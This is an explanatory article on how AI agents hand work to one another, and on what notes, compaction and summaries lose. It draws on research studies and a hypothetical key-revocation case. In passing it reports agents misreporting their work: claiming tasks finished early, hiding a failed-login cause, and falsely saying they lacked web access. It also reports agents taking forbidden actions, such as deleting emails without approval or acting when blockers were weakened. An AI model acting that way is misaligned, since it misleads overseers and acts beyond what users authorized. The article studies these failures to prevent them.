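# Shared records for handoffs between AI agents: where findings are kept and how they can be verified

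## How work passes from one AI agent to the next

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model can write a request to open a file, run a command or query a service. A program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Many jobs take longer than one agent can work in one stretch, so a second agent has to continue from what the first one left behind. A handoff is the point at which one agent's work becomes another agent's starting point. The first agent passes on its findings mostly in writing, in a short note or a file that both agents can open. A finding is a statement that an agent has recorded as established and that later work may rely on. The second agent therefore acts on statements that it did not establish itself, and how it can check them depends on what the first agent wrote down, where it wrote it and who could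 change it afterwards.

### What an agent keeps and what it loses

Engineers call each of the model's requests a tool call, and the program that runs the loop a harness. The transcript is the step-by-step log of messages, tool calls and results. A session is one continuous run of an agent, though usage varies. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* uses "session" to mean the log itself.

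A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can take into account at once. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are pieces of words; 200,000 tokens are very roughly 150,000 words of English. Everything in the session takes up room in the window, including the user's messages, the model's replies, the contents of any file it reads and its intermediate reasoning, according to the tutorial site Harvard Agentic Science. An agent that opens a few dozen long files can fill a good part of the window before it has drawn any conclusions.

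Nothing an agent reads during a session changes the model. Training has already fixed the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and the harness supplies the context again at every step. When the session ends, the harness stops doing so, and restarting the same model does not bring the findings back because they were never stored in its weights. Anthropic wrote in a blog post, quoted by VentureBeat, that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

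Only what is saved outside the context window survives, such as file edits, notes or a stored transcript. Even a stored transcript can be lost if it isn't kept somewhere safe. Anthropic's hosted agent service originally kept the session log in the same container (an isolated software environment on a server) as the harness and the working files, so when a container failed, the whole session was lost. The engineers then moved the log out of the container. Anthropic explains that if a harness crashes now, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a smaller-scale remedy, a directory that persists between sessions, where the agent can create, read, update and delete files.

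Storing a transcript does not by itself convey its contents to the next agent. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected transcripts that averaged more than 15,000 lines each. An agent that read one in full would use up much of its context window on its predecessor's work, so successors tend to get a summary or a note instead.

### Three common situations

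The least visible handoff happens inside what looks like a single job. In compaction, when the context window is nearly full, the harness has the model summarize the work so far, removes the older messages and lets the model continue from the summary. The user sees the same agent on the same task, but all later work depends on the summary. Anthropic calls such choices about what to keep irreversible because it is hard to know which parts later steps will need, and says the removed messages can be recovered only if the system has stored them. A related technique, trimming, deletes selected material such as old tool results. Those results are often the evidence for a conclusion, so the conclusion can stay in the context after its evidence has been deleted. Summaries also lose detail, and researchers have measured how much.

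In another kind of handoff, a coordinating agent splits a task into parts and starts a subagent for each. Each subagent works in its own context window and sends back a condensed result. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that runs three to five subagents in parallel. The lead agent first saves its plan to a memory outside the context, since the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. On the company's internal test, this arrangement beat a single agent by 90.2%, but multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

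Information can be lost in both directions between a coordinator and its subagents. A vague instruction from the coordinator is enough to cause this. When told to research "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The coordinator, in turn, sees only what a subagent chooses to report. Cemri and colleagues describe a run in which a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had just opened documentation stating that the username was the account's phone number. It tried the email address anyway, failed, and reported that the credentials were wrong without mentioning the phone number. The supervisor did not ask, and the login attempts kept failing. For material that would lose detail in this "game of telephone", Anthropic recommends that subagents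 save their full output in an external store and pass the coordinator a reference to it.

In the third situation, the first agent's session has ended with the work unfinished, and a new agent takes over. This successor has the least to go on of the three, because none of the earlier context carries over automatically and the first agent is no longer running to answer questions. In Anthropic's method for long software projects, as VentureBeat reported it, an initializer agent sets up the environment, then a coding agent makes some progress in each session and leaves files for the next. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) lists what went wrong without such files: incomplete features, duplicated work, and projects that an agent declared finished too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to wrap up tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit,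 so Anthropic's engineers built resets into the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the resets served no purpose.

Cemri and colleagues published an early study of how groups of agents fail in March 2025; the figures here are from the April revision. They ran seven open-source multi-agent systems, and experienced annotators read more than 150 transcripts from five of them. The annotators had no fixed list of errors; they named failures as they found them and merged the names until no new kinds appeared. Three annotators then tested the list. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, began at 0.24 and, after they rewrote the definitions, reached 0.92 and 0.84 on two fresh batches. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the rest of a collection of about 200 transcripts. The study found 14 kinds of failure in three categories: faults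 in the system's specification (41.8% of failures), misalignment between agents, meaning poor coordination (36.9%), and missing or inadequate verification (21.3%). A diagram in the same paper gives 31.4% for misalignment, so the share is best read as "about a third". It also doesn't measure bad handoffs. The largest item in the category, at 14.0%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action; withheld information accounts for 1.7% and ignored input for 0.2%, while lost conversation history (3.3%) is counted under specification. The study is now more than a year and a half old and used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, so it is more useful as a list of possible failures than as a guide to how often they occur in current agents.

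### An example: revoking an old key

In a hypothetical case, a company's services sign their messages with secret keys so that receivers can check where the messages came from. The company wants to revoke an old key, K1, which means every system will stop accepting signatures made with it. If a service still signs with K1, revoking the key will break that service, because other systems will reject its messages. But as long as K1 stays valid, anyone who has obtained a copy can keep forging messages.

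Agent A's task is to check 40 configuration files, which hold the services' settings, for use of K1. A's session ends, and A leaves this handoff note:

> No service uses K1; safe to revoke once security approves.

Agent B's task is to revoke the key. B has the note and the tools it needs, but none of A's context. The note contains a statement of fact, a judgement based on it and a condition, but does not mention the 40 files.

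B might first check whether A opened all 40 files and searched each one for K1, because agents sometimes report work they did not do. B can check this in the transcript of A's session, if somebody kept it. A transcript showing 40 files opened and 40 searches with their results would be good evidence that A did the work. If it showed only 31, A stopped short, even if the note implies otherwise.

Suppose A did search all 40 files and found K1 in none of them. That shows only that the files did not contain that string when A read them, whereas the finding in the note is that no service uses the key. A service might load its key from a central secrets store and never name it in a configuration file. A file might refer to K1 by an older label. There might be a forty-first service, or somebody might have edited one of the files after A read it. Even a perfect transcript of A's session would not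 rule out these possibilities. B would have to find out how the company's services get their keys, and A may never have looked into that.

B also needs to know that the note in the shared store is the complete note A wrote, and that the transcript has no missing entries. If A's note ended with an exception for one service, and a faulty script or a person with write access deleted that last line, the rest would still read as a complete sentence. Technical methods exist for detecting such changes, but they check only whether the text changed after A wrote it, so a note that was false when A wrote it will pass.

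A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A could have guessed right without opening a file. A could also have done everything asked, in a record that nobody has changed since, and still be wrong about K1. B is allowed to revoke the key only if the finding is true and security has approved, but B can't see directly whether the finding is true. B has to rely on a note, perhaps a transcript, and whatever it can check for itself.

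The condition at the end of the note adds a complication if the security team approves the revocation because of A's note. B then sees a finding and an approval in the store that appear to support each other, but both depend on what A did in one session.

### Why "ground truth" is an ambitious name

A shared record that some agents write and others read is not "ground truth", because ground truth comes from a source independent of the thing it checks. In aerial surveying, the term means measurements taken on the ground to check what an image seems to show. In machine learning, it means the correct answers against which people score a model. Sharing a record is useful because every reader starts from the same statement, but if that statement is wrong, every reader starts from the same mistake. Disagreement between two agents is the usual sign of a problem, and it may never appear when both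 rely on the same faulty record.

Recent experiments give some reason to worry that agents will not catch such mistakes unprompted. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues studied more than 2,500 recorded runs across 488 scenarios, with models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026). No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although agents occasionally redid a calculation. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a shell script. The whole group came to accept false reports like this, and the agents stopped retrying.

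Another of their cases is closer to K1. An agent working on an antitrust matter stated in its final document that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. A peer agent had the report, but the first agent had never contacted that peer. The first agent had gone from "I did not find it" to "it is not there", and B has to worry about the same step in A's note.

The setting differs from a handoff inside one company. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave each agent its own client and environment, with no shared files, and in some scenarios the clients' interests conflicted. An agent ought to have the most reason to check what it hears in such a setting, so the result is not reassuring about agents that read a colleague's note. However, the result covers only checks that agents made on their own initiative, not how well they would check if instructed to.

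Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) report a related result in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, which examines 3,211 failed runs in which agents answered questions over several rounds and saw one another's answers. Most of the failures concerned how the agents reached agreement or failed to recover from an error, rather than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many emerged only after the agents had first seen their peers' responses. Groups sometimes lost a correct answer that only a minority held. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often sharing answers helps or harms overall, but it does show that agents can agree on a wrong answer while a right one is available. If a third agent read A's note and added "confirmed: K1 is unused" to the store without opening the files itself, B would have a second entry but no more evidence.

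## What is lost when findings are summarised

When a successor fails after reading a handoff note, the first agent may never have worked out what the successor needed, or it may have worked it out but not written it down. On a real task it is hard to tell which, because nobody has an independent list of what there was to find. Liu (2026) avoided this problem in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* by building small artificial tasks with known rules and checking the agents' notes against those rules.

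### Fifty-six worlds with hidden rules

Each task, which Liu calls a world, is a small program that shows the agent a text screen and accepts one to five short actions at a time. In one world the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The states of two of the lamps (off, dim, bright or blinking) indicate how the agent has to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials match and the agent has made one further move first. If three moves go by without a correct completion, everything stops. The screen shows none of these rules, and nobody tells the agent the goal.

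An attempt, or life, ends when the agent runs out of moves, triggers a rule that stops the program or reaches the goal. Five marks on the screen show the agent's progress, and the score is the highest mark reached, from 0 to 5. Each world has sixteen versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values, and consecutive lives always use different versions. The next agent can therefore still use a rule that an earlier agent found, but a memorised sequence of moves is nearly useless to it.

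Each world also comes with a list of five to eight facts that make up its rules, and a "designer's note" that states them in at most 300 characters. A reference model, deepseek-v4.1-flash, reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with the designer's note and in 0.6% without it. So a writer who knows the rules can convey them in 300 characters, though it takes some skill. Several designer's notes that stated every rule still failed this test and had to be reworded.

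Liu compared six conditions. The letters below stand for average scores. For conditions with eight lives, the average covers only lives five to eight, when there has been time to learn.

- **Solo (S):** an agent plays one life with no information.
- **Relay (R):** eight agents play one life each. Each receives only the previous agent's note of at most 300 characters, and writes the next note from that note and its own life.
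- **Compaction relay (C):** as in Relay, but an agent that is writing a note can also read the complete record of all earlier lives. It does not see that record while playing.
- **Record relay (F):** eight agents play one life each, and each receives the complete record of the earlier lives instead of a note.
- **Memory (M):** one agent plays all eight lives and keeps everything it has seen and said.
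- **Oracle (O):** an agent plays one life with the designer's note.

All six models learned less in Relay than in Memory. Over the 56 worlds, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.96 in Solo, 3.77 in Relay and 4.41 in Memory. The notes therefore passed on 1.81 of the 2.45 marks that a single agent gained from its history. Liu calls the missing 0.64 the handoff loss. The loss was 26% of the gain for this model, 19% for gpt-6-astra (the strongest of the six) and between 30% and 48% for the other four.

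Liu also expressed the loss as the number of lives a single agent needed to do as well as the eighth agent in a chain. This was about four for four of the six models, 2.5 for gpt-5.6-luna and 3.0 for deepseek-v4.1-flash. On average, the chains were still improving at the end, so they were learning more slowly than single agents but had not stopped.

The loss was largest on worlds that a model could only just learn. gpt-6.1-sol lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) on the 13 worlds it solved within two lives, but 1.01 marks on the 23 that took it more than four lives or that it never solved. Weaker models lost little on the worlds that were hardest for them, because they had learned little there to pass on in a note. They lost most on worlds that the strongest models found easy.

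### Splitting the loss into three parts

Relay differs from Memory in three ways: the agent changes after every life, the successor receives only 300 characters, and each writer sees only the previous note and one life. The two conditions in between allow Liu to separate these:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The equation always holds because F and C cancel out, and it is informative because each bracket compares two conditions that differ in one respect. M − F is the loss from changing the agent, since the player has every earlier screen and action in both conditions but did not play those lives itself in Record relay. F − C is the loss from compressing once, when the next player receives a short note based on the complete record instead of the record itself. C − R is the loss from compressing repeatedly, since the length limit and the request to the writer are the same in both conditions,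 but the writer in Relay works from the previous note.

On the ten worlds where gpt-6.1-sol lost most, R was 1.65, C was 3.47, F was 4.29 and M was 4.24:

4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65)

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the agent had no measurable effect on the score, one compression lowered it by 0.82 marks, and repeated compression lowered it by a further 1.82 marks, or 70% of the total loss. The test covered only ten worlds, though, and the 95% interval for the loss from changing the agent runs from −0.57 to 0.53 marks, so a loss of half a mark remains possible.

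On its own ten worst worlds, gpt-6-astra lost 1.08 marks to repeated compression, 82% of its net loss. Its fresh agents did slightly better with the record than the agent that had experienced the recorded events (M − F was −0.49), which offset part of the loss from compression. The weaker gpt-5.6-terra lost 0.81 marks to repeated compression, 40% of its total loss, and about as much to a single compression. It apparently wrote poorer summaries even when it had the full record.

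These percentages probably overstate the effect, because each model's ten worlds are the ones where its loss was largest, and some of those losses will have been large partly because the chains were unlucky. On all 56 worlds, giving the writer the full record recovered 0.39 of gpt-6.1-sol's 0.64 marks of loss, or about 60%. On the 29 worlds that Liu ran for gpt-6-astra, it recovered 0.45 of 0.54. Repeated compression still accounts for most of the loss in both cases. Record relay was expensive, so Liu ran it only on the ten worst worlds for each of three models, and the full three-way split exists only for those.

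### What the notes left out

Liu's explanation is that agents record conclusions in their notes, but when a rule takes several agents to work out, the first few have only scattered observations that no single agent can interpret. Each agent leaves its observations out of its note because it doesn't know they matter, so the next agent can't compare them with its own.

Something similar could happen with the key K1. Suppose agent A notices that three of its 40 configuration files have no key setting, but considers this unimportant and leaves it out of its note. A later agent sees the three services that use those files contacting a central secrets store, which also seems unimportant by itself. Together, the two observations suggest that those services load their keys from somewhere A never searched. But A's observation is only in its transcript, and an agent that receives A's note has no reason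 to look there.

To track individual facts, Liu had a separate model read each note and answer a multiple-choice question about every rule, with "the note does not say" as an option. Two such readers agreed on 91.1% of 1,591 judgements. In gpt-6.1-sol's Relay notes, the share of facts stated correctly rose from 30% after the first life to 50% by the fifth and then stopped rising. A correct fact was still correct in the next note 89% of the time, while a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time.

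Errors in the notes tended to persist. When a note by gpt-6.1-sol got a fact wrong, the next note corrected it in 16% of cases and repeated the error in 60%; for gpt-6-astra, the figures were 20% and 49%. Wrong statements made up only 6% of the facts in gpt-6.1-sol's late notes and 4% in gpt-6-astra's, so missing rules explain far more of the loss than false ones. In the ten worst worlds, however, 18% of the claims in gpt-6.1-sol's late notes were false, and 65% only recorded what had happened in one game.

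Liu tried three changes to the writer's instructions on gpt-6.1-sol's ten worst worlds, and none improved the score nearly as much as access to the record did. Asking the writer to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one gave a score of 1.98, against 1.65 with the plain request. Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave 1.57 at 300 characters, and at 600 characters it did worse than the plain request (1.95 against 2.48). At 1,500 characters, asking the writer to mark what had been verified and record unexplained observations gave 3.49, against 3.83 with the plain request. These instructions can help the writer organise what it has, but the missing observations are from lives it never saw. With the record available, 300-character notes scored 3.47, and on the worlds that Liu graded, they stated 47% of the facts correctly instead of 24%.

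A longer note did help, however. An ordinary Relay note of 1,500 characters scored 3.83, slightly above a 300-character note backed by the full record, and 3,000 characters brought no further gain. Liu sees the longer note as a partial substitute for the record because it has room for raw observations as well as conclusions. It is the obvious alternative for a builder who can't keep the record, though eight lives are too few to show how well it would work over fifty handoffs.

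The design comes from an experiment with people. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), ten chains of eight players tried unfamiliar video games with two lives each. Every player could edit the message inherited from the previous player. Unlike the model chains, the human chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But the human players met the same game each time, and many of Liu's worlds need more than one life to work out, so the difference may not mean that people write better handoff notes.

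### Summaries of summaries in longer work

Many agents work in relay within a single job, so the condition is less artificial than its harshness may suggest. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how an agent carries its compacted context forward, so that each later compaction works on the output of earlier ones.

A fact can be cut from a summary for length even though no summary writer judged it unimportant. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traces a line about a user's preferred skincare brand through a memory that gpt-6-luna rewrote after every session. In session 8, the line was 40% of the way through the text. By session 30, newer material had pushed it to 93%. Each of the next five rewrites ran over the word limit, so the system cut off the end, and the line was gone by session 35.

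Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, tested how repeated compaction affected 20 project constraints scattered through an 88-turn conversation, such as a client's veto of a particular database. After three rounds, the model still had 46% of them right. It carried on with default choices for the rest, without reporting any uncertainty. A summary can also keep a requirement but weaken it, for instance by changing "once security approves" to "security is aware".

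These results don't show that writing from the record would have done better, but an experiment with machine-learning agents comes closer to showing it. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt the same problem 50 or 100 times, changing only how the harness handled past attempts. The baseline dropped the oldest attempts when the context was full. Replacing them with a rolling summary improved scores by only 0.3% on average. Writing a separate digest of each attempt, and letting the agent reopen any attempt in full, improved them by 8.6% and was the best method in all six combinations of model and benchmark. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of writing each digest directly from its attempt from the effect of keeping the originals available. Still, it supports Liu's result on tasks that are much closer to real work.

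Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much less reason to worry about performance. They ran coding agents on long tasks and varied how early compaction began. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether they compacted rarely or often. Saving the full history to a file before each compaction did not raise scores, and it seemed to lower those of GPT-5.3-Codex on one benchmark. The test differs from Liu's, though, so this result may not count against keeping the record. In Compaction relay the writer had the record in front of it as it wrote the note, whereas the coding agent knew where the file was but had to decide to open it.

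The better explanation, which Salle and colleagues also favour, is that these agents needed little that was only in the summary. They could reread their code from disk, but the task's rules against cheating appeared only in the opening message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of that rise may come from the mix of models, because the GPT models compacted far more often than Claude Opus 4.6 and dropped more rules each time.

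### Taking over an interrupted coding task

A coding project therefore offers a successor a good deal besides the note. KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much a note adds to what the project already offers. Their paper, *Handoff Debt*, defines the term as the extra effort a successor spends because its predecessor's work is unclear or incomplete.

They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real code repository and hidden tests judge the result. A first agent, running the open model Qwen3.6-27B, began each task. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. Not every run reached the last of these, so there were 181 interruption points. At each one they froze the repository and started a successor from exactly that state,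 in four separate runs:

- With the **repository only**, the successor had the files and the original task description.
- With the **raw trace**, it also had the predecessor's log of commands, results and edits.
- With **summary notes**, it had a free-form summary that a model had written from that log.
- With **structured notes**, it had a record with fixed fields, such as the files changed, the latest test command and its result, remaining uncertainty and the recommended next step.

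KC and Budathoki used three open models as successors, for a total of 2,172 runs. They measured effort in agent events (individual actions and tool results) and in prompt tokens (the total text the model processed over the run).

| Successor | Material received | Tasks solved | Median events | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63M |
| Qwen | Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 811k |
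| Qwen | Summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 602k |
| Qwen | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 660k |
| Gemma | Repository only | 42.5% | 49 | 738k |
| Gemma | Raw trace | 49.2% | 21 | 300k |
| Gemma | Summary notes | 44.2% | 33 | 319k |
| Gemma | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 317k |
| Devstral | Repository only | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94M |
| Devstral | Raw trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66M |
| Devstral | Summary notes | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30M |
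| Devstral | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30M |

All three kinds of handoff material saved effort with every successor. The raw trace cut the median number of events by 57–59%, and the notes cut it by 20–46%. Prompt tokens fell by 42–63%. The raw trace saved tokens even though its opening prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, against roughly 10,000 for either kind of note. The model processes its context again at every step, so a successor that needs far fewer steps can start with a longer prompt and still process less text overall. The token counts do not include the tokens used to write the notes.

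The effect on the successor's solve rate was smaller. The raw trace raised the rate for all three models, by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points. The notes clearly raised it only for Devstral, and the gains for Qwen and Gemma were small enough to be due to chance.

Much of Devstral's gain from notes came from not breaking finished work. At 61 of the interruption points, the predecessor had already fixed the problem, and the successor only had to leave the fix alone. Devstral ended with a working solution in 47 of these cases with the repository only, and in 60 with summary notes. That difference of 13 accounts for most of the 17 additional tasks it solved with summary notes. On the 110 tasks that still needed completing, summary notes raised the number it solved only from 15 to 18.

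Handoff material was most useful after a failed test. A successor that sees only the files can't tell what the predecessor tested, what failed or why it then changed the code. At these points the repository-only runs were the longest, with a median of 191 events for Devstral. Adding the raw trace doubled Devstral's solve rate from 19.4% to 38.7%. With only 31 such points, the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

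No format was best in every case. KC and Budathoki describe one task that only the successor with the raw trace solved, because the exact history of the attempt mattered. In another, only the successor with the structured notes succeeded. Those notes identified the bug, the relevant test and what was doubtful about the partial fix. In a third, the structured notes left it unclear whether the predecessor's tests had passed, and the successor using them failed, while those with the raw trace or the summary succeeded. These cases show how a format can help or fail, but each format was run only once at each point, so luck may have decided any one of them.

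Some notes kept the general account but lost an exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next edit. Some successors accepted the interpretation in their predecessor's notes and continued with an unproductive approach, even though every prompt told them to treat the handoff as historical notes and verify important claims against the repository. With raw traces, some successors spent effort separating old dead ends from useful evidence. Gemma solved 19 unfinished tasks with the repository only, 17 with summary notes and 18 with structured notes, so for that model the notes saved effort but did not lead to more solutions.

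### Where the two experiments agree and differ

In both experiments, a new agent could make good use of its predecessor's full record. Liu's fresh agents did about as well with it as an agent that had played every life, and all three coding successors had their highest overall solve rate with the raw trace. Prescribing a format for the notes did not help much. Liu's ledger did not improve them, and in the coding tasks structured notes performed about as well as free-form ones.

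Both experiments also suggest that success rates don't capture all the harm from losing information. A third shows this more clearly. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Shuyu Liu, 2026, a different author with the same surname) found that discarding older context left GPT-5.5's completion rate on planning tasks statistically unchanged but roughly tripled the number of calls it made to look up information, from 21.0 to 63.9. There was no such increase in a second environment, where the agent could observe the relevant state again.

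KC and Budathoki studied a single handoff, or one compression in Liu's terms, in which a model wrote the notes from the predecessor's full log. They found that notes keep much of the benefit of the raw trace. This is compatible with Liu's finding that a chain of notes loses a lot, but it does not show how much would remain for a fifth or tenth successor. KC and Budathoki also measured the benefit of having a note over having none, while Liu measured the loss compared with a complete history.

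Liu's worlds are small and synthetic, and Liu acknowledges that the size of the loss may not carry over to ordinary work. Liu's code is not public, which makes the result harder to check. The coding tasks are realistic, but every successor received a written description of the problem, so no handoff could lose it. The successors were also fairly small open models.

Revoking K1 has something in common with both. Agent B can read the 40 configuration files again, just as an agent taking over a coding task can reread the repository, so a poor note about them would mostly slow it down. How the company's services obtain their keys is more like one of Liu's hidden rules, because the answer may depend on observations from several sessions. If agent B hands the job to a third agent, it should consult A's transcript when writing its own note, rather than just add a line to A's note.

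## What a handoff record has to state

The condition in agent A's note, "once security approves", can appear in every later summary and still be ignored. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to send a redacted vendor summary before a deadline. A reviewing agent notices that sharing the summary outside the company requires a security review and that nobody has given approval. The handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality that should not delay sending the summary. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

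### When a requirement becomes a remark

Sun and colleagues distinguish between information that is still available and information that keeps its role. In their example, the last agent could still mention that approval was missing, but this information had lost its role of preventing the sending. Someone who compared the facts in the handoff with the facts in the review would find nothing missing. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for the same kind of loss over a whole run, where a constraint still appears in a prompt or summary but no longer governs what the agents do.

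A blocker is a condition that rules out certain actions until someone resolves it. Sun and colleagues describe it with four fields:

- the **stop status**, which marks the action as forbidden for now;
- the **unmet prerequisite**, which has to be met before the action is allowed;
- the **responsible authority**, who can resolve the matter;
- the **permitted fallback**, which is what an agent may do in the meantime.

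The experiment used synthetic office tasks, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log, and fixed the forbidden actions for each task in advance. A reviewing model received the full context and correctly identified the blocker in all 1,296 main episodes, so no later failure came from the reviewer missing it. A separate model call then wrote the handoff. In the control conditions, the handoff carried the blocker over directly. In most of the others, the writing model was under some pressure to recast the blocker, for instance by fitting it into an existing plan. Finally, an executor agent received the handoff and the goal, but not the full policy, and chose an action.

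The control handoffs kept every blocker, and no executor given these handoffs chose a forbidden action. Under "ownership deferral", where the handoff leaves whoever acts next to sort out the approval, 76.7% of handoffs weakened or lost the blocker and 60.8% of executors chose a forbidden action. Under "multihop compression", where the handoff goes through successive summaries, the figures were 97.2% and 31.9%. One model wrote all the summaries in a single response, so this test only imitates a real chain of agents.

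Since the researchers designed these conditions to weaken blockers, the rates don't measure how often ordinary handoffs fail. The rates also varied widely between models. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, although 22.7% of its handoffs had a damaged blocker. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in its thinking mode, chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes.

### Repairing the record or checking before acting

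To test the effect of repairs, Sun and colleagues gave 64 handoffs, nearly all with a damaged blocker, to each of two executor setups. They repeated this with some or all of the four fields restored, and again with the handoffs unrepaired but the executor's instructions changed. Each row below covers 128 runs.

| What the executor received | Recognised the blocker | Chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
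| Damaged handoff | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| All except the authority | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the fallback | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Damaged handoff, plus an instruction to check for authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Damaged handoff, plus a strict authorization rule | 85.9% | 0.0% |

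The stop status had the largest effect. In a separate test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop status cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0.0%. Adding only the fallback cut them to 10.9%, and adding only the authority cut them to 21.9%. Telling the executor only about the prerequisite, that approval was missing, left them at 73.4%.

This result comes partly from the set-up, because the executor's basic instructions were to take a safe fallback when the handoff contained an explicit blocker and to proceed despite caveats. The label therefore works for an agent that knows what it means. Once a handoff contained the stop status, the other three fields did not reduce forbidden actions further, but without them an agent can't tell what would lift the stop, whom to ask or what it may do while it waits.

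The last two rows of the table show that an executor can behave well with a bad record. An instruction to check for authorization reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%, but it left the handoffs unchanged, and 95.3% of them still had a damaged blocker. An operator who looked only at the actions would conclude that the handoffs were fine. The next agent to read the same record without that instruction would be as likely to take a forbidden action as before the instruction was added. For an action as risky as revoking a key, it makes sense to both repair the record and check for authorization.

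Other kinds of restriction are lost just as easily. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested summaries of conversations that contained both useful facts and restrictions on their use, such as "for the scheduler only". They scored how well each survived from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning fully intact. When limited to 25 words, GPT-5-mini's summaries scored 0.997 on facts but 0.690 on restrictions.

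The wording of a limit also mattered. When a handoff included a sensitive fact with the advice "use discretion", the next agent disclosed the fact in 44 of 48 runs, counting paraphrases. That number fell to 8 when the handoff labelled the fact confidential, and to 2 when it included a direct instruction not to disclose the fact.

An ordinary compaction can also remove a limit altogether. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent complies at first. The compacted summary then drops the condition and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deletes emails without approval. The paper proposes extracting such conditions and storing them separately from the task summary, so that they are not shortened along with it.

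### Agent A's note, field by field

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a handoff as "a data contract before it is a workflow step" in its guidance *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation*. It recommends that the package contain at least a description of the task, the completed work, any stored material and the reason for the handoff. It also recommends numbering the versions of the format so that a receiving agent can reject a malformed package. This is enough to transfer a task, but the receiving agent also has to judge a finding, and the sending agent could fill in every item without giving any evidence for it.

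Agent A's note read "No service uses K1; safe to revoke once security approves." As a fuller record, with invented file names and numbers, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The text "K1" does not occur in any of the 40 files examined. |
| Hypothesis | No service uses K1. This depends on the items under "Not checked". |
| Files examined | All 40 files in `services/config`, revision 7c1e; names in `k1-files.txt` |
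| Evidence | `k1-search.txt`, lines 1–40, digest 93ab07; transcript of session 0412, entries 12–58 |
| Method | One case-sensitive text search for "K1" in each file |
| Not checked | Older labels for K1; keys loaded from the central secrets store; services with no file in this folder; edits after revision 7c1e |
| Unexplained | Three files have no key setting: billing, export, mail |
| Blocker: stop status | STOP. Do not revoke K1. |
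| Blocker: unmet prerequisite | Approval from security. Task instruction: "Revoke only after security has approved in writing." |
| Blocker: responsible authority | The security team. No agent can give this approval. |
| Blocker: permitted fallback | Leave K1 valid and request approval, with this record attached. |
| Author and time | Agent A, session 0412, 3 March, 14:20 UTC |

The claim now covers only what A's search could show, and B can test it by running the search again. The note's broader statement is still worth recording as a hypothesis because B's task depends on it. In *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their agents' notes. An entry counts as a fact if it records, for example, what a tool returned, and as a hypothesis if it is an interpretation that the agent may have to revise.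 They add that these labels organise the agent's current beliefs but do not certify them as true.

"Files examined" and "Evidence" are separate fields because an agent can read a document without finding anything that supports its conclusion. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) separates "use", which means only that the harness supplied some material to a step, from "support", and calls reporting use as support a common overclaim. If A had also opened the company's guide to key rotation and found nothing about K1, the guide would belong under "Files examined" but not under "Evidence", where it would make the finding look better supported than it is.

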